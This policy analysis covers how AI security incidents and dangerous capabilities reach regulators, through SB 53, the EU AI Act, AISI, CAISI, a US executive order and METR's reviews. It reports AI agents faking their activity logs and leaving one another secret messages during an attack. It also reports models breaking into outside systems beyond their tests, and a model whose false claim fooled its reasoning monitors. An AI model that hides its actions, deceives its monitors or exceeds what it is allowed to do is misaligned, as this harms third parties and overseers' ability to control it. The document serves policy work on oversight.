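The most dependable reports would have come from the victims, but the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Their reporting deadlines began when Anthropic told them. A data protection authority might then have received a notice on the day Anthropic published its account, and learned less from the notice than from the account.

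It is less clear whether Anthropic had to tell the AI Office. The thefts involved unlawful access to real systems, and if they exposed Europeans' personal data, that might count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. But most of the AI Act's incident categories require serious harm, and the theft of several hundred rows of data may not qualify. Anthropic's July account mentions contact with the victims, its testing partner, PyPI and METR, but not with any regulator.

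Mission Local reported that California's SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" either.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why OpenAI's case was difficult. The attack caused no injury or billion-dollar loss, so only the clause on deception could apply. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence appeared after Snow had spoken. OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the hardest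 part of the definition to prove.

Anthropic reported no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. However, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that the internet was simulated as true. Lawyers could dispute whether that is deception. The developer decides first and can resolve the doubt in its own favour by not filing a report.

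### What a report would have told a bank supervisor

The break-ins are weak evidence of new hacking skill. According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. A supervisor would have learned more about the upper limit of the models' ability from AISI's simulations.

But the incidents give some evidence of whether real targets notice an attack, which the simulations could not test because they had no active defenders. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and at least two victims noticed nothing. Those two were not necessarily well defended, so they are little evidence about large banks, but better evidence about the small suppliers on which large banks depend.

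Reporting deadlines run from discovery, so they cannot shorten the time an incident goes unnoticed. At least one of the first three incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it, and the January incident took about seven months to find. New York's 72-hour rule would not have brought reports any sooner while the transcripts were unread. A duty to search records for such incidents would have saved months, whereas New York's deadline is only 12 days shorter than California's.

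Faster reporting also reduces accuracy. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it regretted its earlier confidence about what Claude believed. A report filed within 72 hours would have contained the July explanation and missed the fourth incident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow developers to correct their reports but do not require them to.

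### Proposals for near misses and new abilities

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose findings informed SB 53, recommended a system for reporting adverse events. Arnold and Llerena now propose triggering a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced ability in a field such as hacking or biology, or shows that a safeguard has failed. OpenAI's attack and the Claude break-ins would both have qualified. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

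The volume of reports is a serious objection to a reporting duty if the trigger is loose. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and the important ones are easy to overlook. In Anthropic's wider search, an automated first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second review reduced them to the same four incidents. A duty to report every suspicious transcript would swamp any office in California, whereas a duty to report every confirmed break-in to an outsider's system would have produced four reports from Anthropic.

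An Office of Emergency Services spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, but it doesn't justify leaving out a case in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) asks California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and treats how to sort reports as one of the main decisions in applying the law. Developers could report routine near misses as quarterly totals and file individual reports only when a model affects a real third party or escapes its test environment.

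**Liability** is harder to deal with. Anthropic and OpenAI published their break-ins voluntarily. Both later received demands from the FTC, and California's attorney general opened an investigation of the OpenAI attack. A developer that had kept quiet might have avoided both kinds of scrutiny. A general duty to report would reduce this unfairness, because honest companies would no longer be the only ones exposing themselves to legal action, but developers would still be tempted to look less carefully for incidents.

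Aviation regulators have a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports for the US aviation authority. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. An AI scheme could offer similar protection for near misses, provided it excluded cases with real victims. Otherwise a developer could gain immunity by reporting a break-in before the victim noticed it.

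Industry resists these duties. A California Assembly committee, analysing another bill on AI in critical infrastructure, noted that opponents' main concern seemed to disappear once legislators removed its incident-reporting system. Reporting costs money, but a short form costs little compared with the search that precedes it, so the opposition may have more to do with what happens to the report afterwards.

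Secrecy matters because a detailed report could help attackers and because victims have a right to privacy. Anthropic published only the PyPI transcript, to protect the other organisations. A bank supervisor needs to know only the model and version, what the model did, the date, who has access and whether the flaw is still open. The receiving office could send these facts to sector regulators within a day and keep the technical details to itself.

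A model can gain a new ability without anything going wrong, so reports of new abilities need a different trigger from incident reports. Some developers have voluntarily committed to making such reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework provided for telling governments about certain dangerous capabilities, although the company had published no framework for serious incidents. Under commitments like this, the developer decides when an ability has become dangerous.

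A new statute could instead require developers to report whenever a model passes a named test, a duty that existing information powers may not support. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, a developer can avoid reporting by testing less. The law would therefore have to require the test as well as the report.

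Incident reporting would work for a handful of large developers. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its computing threshold, and a criminal who runs downloaded weights on a private machine will not report incidents.

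## Warnings from AI institutes and access before release

An institute that tests a model before release can warn regulators before anyone comes to harm. The three that matter most are AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Each gets access to models on a different basis, and none has a general duty to share its findings with banking, medical device or data regulators.

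### What AISI and CAISI may see

AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department and has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on agreements with developers, and the detailed terms appear to be confidential. Its access can go beyond what the public gets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release, which made refusals less likely to hide an ability.

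Bailey told MPs that the Bank of England hears from AISI partly through the financial sector's resilience group, which met AISI and the NCSC in May and issued guidance on the new models in June. However, Bailey dates the Bank's focus on AI and hacking to the release of Mythos, which AISI had tested beforehand. This suggests that AISI's early results did not reach the Bank in time for it to start sooner. AISI may have had to wait for Anthropic's announcement before sharing them.

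CAISI's access is also voluntary. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that CAISI's parent agency agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests. Many other leading developers have since offered their models too, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Those public reports were the easiest way for a state bank examiner or a foreign supervisor to learn what CAISI had found.

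### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches, or is certain to reach, 10²⁵ training operations. The notice covers the model's size but includes little about its abilities. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also send the Office a safety report on each such model, generally by the day of release. The report covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

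Since August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce these duties:

- Under Article 91 it can demand a developer's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92 it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It must first find the developer's information insufficient, or be investigating a risk to the whole EU.
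- Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous model. A bank supervisor can't issue such an alert, but it could take its evidence to the panel.

The Office has much less freedom to pass on what it learns, because Article 78 makes developers' information confidential. Article 75 makes one useful exception, for a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The authority can ask the Office for that information, and the Office must answer within 30 days. Financial supervisors will generally be the national authority for high-risk systems that banks use. But the rules for those systems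 are not yet in force, and the exception would not cover a question about criminals attacking a payment network, because that question would not concern a bank's own AI system.

The Act also applies to models on the EU market. A model that an American developer uses only internally, or shares only with American partners, may fall outside it.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Developers' consent | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
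| Possible access | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Major new models before and after release | Safety reports, other documents, the model and its source code |
| Route to sector regulators | Published results, advice and industry meetings | No public duty; reportedly told to stop publishing | Answers to some national investigations; otherwise confidential |

### Thirty days' notice for Washington

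President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) created a second American route. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

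A month's notice, added to the time open-weight models take to catch up in hacking, would give a bank supervisor five to eight months to prepare banks. But the order gives bank, health and data regulators no formal role. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The order does not name the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the FDA, the FTC or the OCC (a Treasury bureau). They could take part only through a clause on coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". In April the Federal Reserve's chair had helped warn the largest banks in person, so the formal arrangement includes fewer financial authorities than the improvised one did.

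Under the order, community banks and rural hospitals should get help with AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small bank might therefore receive a model to defend itself, even though its examiner has no right to know how the model scored.

The Treasury also runs a new clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Regulators could use its work without knowing which model found a flaw. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

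**The framework is secret.** Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August; according to Fortune (2026), only a handful of companies reportedly attended. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model. During the review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

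In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed three questions as unresolved: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI. The order lets the US government see a model before any other trusted partner, so if AISI counts as a trusted partner, it may now receive American models later than it used to.

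Two choices make the framework less useful as an early warning, even to the officials who take part in it. It excludes open-weight models, so it would not show when an ability becomes available to anyone with enough computers. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Tests of a nearly finished model are more accurate, but by then an ability may have existed inside the company for months.

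Sector regulators could still benefit from the designation without seeing classified details. If the Treasury told the Federal Reserve and the FDA that a named model was now covered, they would know that the NSA considered its hacking ability serious. De Mooy points out that the government long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

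### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law because it applied to merely using a model. The restriction also covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

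Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on sale could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. If they were right, the government had reacted to a failed safeguard on one product, and banks faced roughly the same threat as they had the week before. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

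The government disclosed no specific threat. A bank supervisor in London or Frankfurt could see that two models had become unavailable, but could not tell whether to prepare banks for a new kind of attack or only for an outage. A useful warning would have included a comparison with other models, the sort of evidence AISI published in April.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had a smoother release. At the government's request, OpenAI limited it to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two cases amount to licensing in all but name. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, had argued that the order could not lawfully create a mandatory system because it invoked no statute allowing one. The critics have a good case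 that the arrangement is no longer truly voluntary. But even a real licensing system would not have helped sector regulators unless licensing officials shared their findings with them.

The action may also make early warning harder. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive. A developer that lets CAISI test a model is now giving evidence to the department that can take the model off the market, so it has a reason to show CAISI less than it did in 2024.

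### The FSB chair's letter

On 31 August Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) summarises the letter. Bailey called hacking the most immediate concern and asked governments to make supporting the safe and responsible release of models a priority. He also said that financial firms and their main suppliers should be ready to respond to attacks and recover from them.

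In July Bailey mostly told MPs what banks should do. By August he was asking for action on how developers release models, which neither financial authorities nor most finance ministers control. The US Treasury Secretary is an exception, as one of the three leaders of the American framework. The Bank of England and the US Treasury also co-chair the G7's group of cyber experts, where the Treasury could warn allies if the secret framework allows it.

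Most countries have no way to test a restricted model. The international network of AI institutes began in 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members. The FSB, by comparison, brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and is in contact with about 70 more. A central bank in a country outside the network can read what AISI publishes, question banks that have access to a model, or test open-weight models itself. Before a closed model is released, the central bank depends on what the US government, the UK government or the developer decides to share.

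Richer countries have a selfish reason to share warnings. Bailey warned in July that weak defences in one country could affect others, because banks and payment systems are connected across borders. A country that receives no warning repairs its systems later, and attackers can use them to reach systems in other countries.

### How much METR could confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outside experts can learn from a developer and how much of it they can publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

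METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. A capability jump would therefore remove their main reason for thinking the risk was low. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker, so a regulator that read only that version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

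METR had much better access for later work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed, nearly as long as AISI's shortest estimate of the open-weight lag.

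The same day, METR published a second assessment, of how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. But METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. This is encouraging for a warning system because a bank supervisor mostly needs the conclusion, though the supervisor would have to trust METR without being able to check its reasoning.

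Access before a release is usually narrower. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days of access through the same kind of connection customers use. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR did not check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR did not design any of these reviews to measure hacking ability, so a financial authority would have needed AISI's results as well.

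### Should developers notify sector regulators directly?

Developers could have a duty to write directly to sector regulators when a model passes a named test. The developer usually knows the result first, and writing directly would prevent any other agency from delaying the news.

The security objection to notifying regulators before release is that too many people would know about the model. If a developer had to notify one banking, one medical device, one competition and one data authority in each of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions, it would send 96 notices. Criminals could learn from a leak which unreleased model was worth stealing, and the leak could move the share price of a listed developer. Short notices without technical details would reduce the risk of theft more than the risk to the share price.

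Sending the notices would be easy for developers, but each of the 96 authorities would need someone who could interpret them. A device regulator without hacking specialists would probably forward its notice to an institute and wait for advice.

The developer would also be judging its own model. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an early-warning threshold, so whether the company had to send a notice could have depended on whose judgement the law used. A fixed public test would leave less room for disagreement, though developers might then train their models with that test in mind.

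### Or should one institute pass on the warnings?

In the second design, developers share new models with a single national institute, which tests them and warns the sector regulators. The James Madison Institute reports that the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed something close to this for CAISI. Their proposal would need no new law. Developers would agree to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, and the government would use existing channels to prepare a response.

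If an AI institute sent one notice to all the regulators, fewer people would handle the secrets and every regulator would receive the same assessment. In April, such a notice could have given British banks and telecoms companies one official description of how much better Mythos was, instead of two. An institute can also test a model with its safeguards off, which few sector regulators could do safely.

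Even specialists such as AISI can have trouble containing hacking tests. In nine of 43 runs of one hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had left the internet connection on, as was then its standard practice, and has since stopped doing so. If every sector regulator ran its own hacking tests, such accidents would probably be more common.

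The Congressional Research Service warns that keeping model details and threat data in one federal repository could attract attackers. The James Madison Institute worries more about politics, and expects any central point of control to become a tool of whichever administration inherits it. The June withdrawal makes this fear reasonable. An institute that only issues warnings would be less tempting to misuse than one that also approves releases, so separate bodies should do the two jobs.

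An institute may also withhold a warning because a minister prefers secrecy or because it fears losing a developer's cooperation. A legal duty to warn named regulators within, say, two working days of confirming a result would make this harder. The duty would have to override any promise of confidentiality to the developer, so AISI and CAISI would need new legislation.

Expert staff are the main expense. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed for the new American reviews, PYMNTS reported. A single institute would still need such experts, but only one team of them.

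### Or should regulators lend staff to the testers?

The third design adds staff from the sector regulators to the testing team. A Bank of England employee could help AISI's specialists build a more realistic test of an attack on a bank, and explain the result to supervisors in terms they use. One person each from the Bank, the FCA, the MHRA, the CMA and the ICO would make a team of five. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported six METR staff at Anthropic, so a group of this size can do useful work.

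The staff could also work inside the developers. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The point about authority is the strongest, since a large bank cannot dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings. Public officials with a legal right of entry would be in a better position than METR, but British sector regulators would need a new law to get that right at a company they do not supervise.

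In both settings, people who spend years working beside a developer's researchers may lose their independence, because they come to share the researchers' outlook or hope for a job there. Regulators could rotate their staff every year or two and bar them from owning shares in the developers, but rotation also wastes some of the expertise they gain.

More testers also mean more people who could leak a model's details. The usual answer is a strict confidentiality agreement, but that could stop a Bank of England employee who learns of a dangerous model from telling the Bank. Any agreement would have to list in advance what the employee may tell the Bank. The list could resemble the short one suggested for incident reports, plus the test that the model passed, how it compares with models already on sale and the planned release date.

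A combination would work better than any of the three alone. Developers would have to notify one institute when a model passed a named test. A team that included sector regulators' staff would check the result and send the short list of models that passed to every regulator concerned. Britain has most of the parts but lacks a duty on developers to notify and a duty on AISI to warn. The EU has the legal powers but would need to loosen the AI Office's confidentiality rules. The US government already receives the models and could start by telling its bank and health regulators which ones the NSA has designated.
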